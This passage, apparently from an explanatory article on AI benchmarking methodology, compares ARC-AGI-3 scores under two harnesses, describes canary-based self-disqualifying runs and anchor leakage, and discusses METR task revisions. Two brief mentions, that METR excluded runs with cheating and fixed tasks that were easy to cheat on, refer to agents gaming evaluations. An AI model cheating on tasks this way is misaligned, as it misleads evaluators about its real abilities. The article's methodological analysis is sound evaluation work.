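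The scores differ because the two harnesses handle the model's memory differently. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and long conversations are condensed so it can still use earlier work. ARC Prize treats the two scores as answers to different questions. The 62.7% measures performance under the same minimal conditions as the model's competitors, and the 99.9% measures performance with the memory features its developer built for it.

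The two headline figures are each harness's best result, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize published the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal reasoning effort, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 36 points to more than 80. Reasoning effort affects scores greatly in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other. ARC Prize disclosed the cost of each run, explained both harnesses, and promised to label both kinds of result on its leaderboard.

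Press reports sometimes dropped the labels. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

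*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI argues that these settings match how people use its models, and that a harness that discards a model's reasoning after every move partly measures the harness. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but it is probably the better guide to what the product can do. Comparing companies, however, requires scores obtained under common conditions. Publishing both scores supports both uses, as long as nobody compares a score from one harness with a score from the other.

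### Runs that disqualify themselves

Evaluators can also build controls into every run and discard the run automatically if a control fails.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, did this in a study of whether AI agents abandon their goals while playing ARC-AGI-3 games. A run counts as invalid in any of three situations:

- Ordinary code rejects more than 25% of the entries that one of the agent's components tries to write to its records.
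- The text shown to the model exceeds a fixed length.
- The model stops repeating "canaries", made-up entries that the software plants in every part of the prompt, often enough.

Failed canaries suggest that information isn't reaching the model, or that the model isn't using it. A low score from such a run would be weak evidence about the agent's goals.

Four of the first eight runs of the architecture were invalid, and Arjmandi traced each failure to a real defect. Without the controls, half of the early data would have come from a faulty set-up. The evidence is limited to one independent researcher's system, which completed no level of any game in 52 valid runs. The controls also can't detect every fault. In one run, a bug credited 96 clicks to the wrong object and produced false signs of drift. An odd pattern in the results revealed the bug.

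Discarding runs can bias a result if the discarded runs differ from the rest. In Arjmandi's study, 55% to 71% of a small model's entries were rejected at first, far above the limit. Adding worked examples to the model's instructions reduced this to zero, so the instructions were at fault. But a similar rule elsewhere might remove a weak model's worst runs and make it look better than it is. METR had a related problem when it excluded runs with cheating and lost its data on some of the longest tasks. An evaluator should set the limits in advance and report how many runs each limit excluded.

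The same idea works with anchors. The laboratory with the 0-to-10 judge could decide beforehand not to publish a monthly comparison if the anchors' average score has moved by more than 0.3. When the average rose by 0.5, the laboratory would then have investigated the judge instead of reporting a corrected gain of 0.3.

### The cost of keeping things fixed

Anchors become less reliable with use, because they may end up in training data whenever a laboratory sends them to another company's judge or publishes them so that others can check its work. A judge that has memorised the anchors' labels will keep scoring them correctly while its other verdicts drift, so the anchors won't reveal the change. If the tested model has seen the anchors, its score rises without any gain in skill.

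Such leaks are hard to confirm. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks responsible for the drop. METR suspects that the model is good at this type of task and that a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot. The scores alone can't rule out a leak, though METR's explanation may well be right.

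It helps to keep anchors private and to replace a few of them each round, while the rest link that round to the previous one. But replacement introduces some error with each link. If each link has a standard error of 0.1 points and the errors are independent, a chain of nine links has a standard error of 0.3 points, as large as the gain in the worked example.

Freezing a test or judge also preserves its errors. In January, METR removed 15 of its tasks and changed 53, generally because their descriptions were confusing, they were easy to cheat on or their scoring contained errors. Leaving them alone would have made the series more consistent but less accurate. Similarly, if a laboratory decides that partial help with a harmful request no longer counts as a refusal, it can't keep using a judge that follows the old definition, even if the judge's scores are stable.

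METR accepted a slight change in what the time horizon measures to get better tasks, and it gave the new version its own number. Similarly, a laboratory changing the judge for its refusal rate can run the old and new judges side by side for a few months and report their results under separate names. The old judge's figures then show whether the model has changed since last year, and the new judge's figures show how often it refuses by the current definition.
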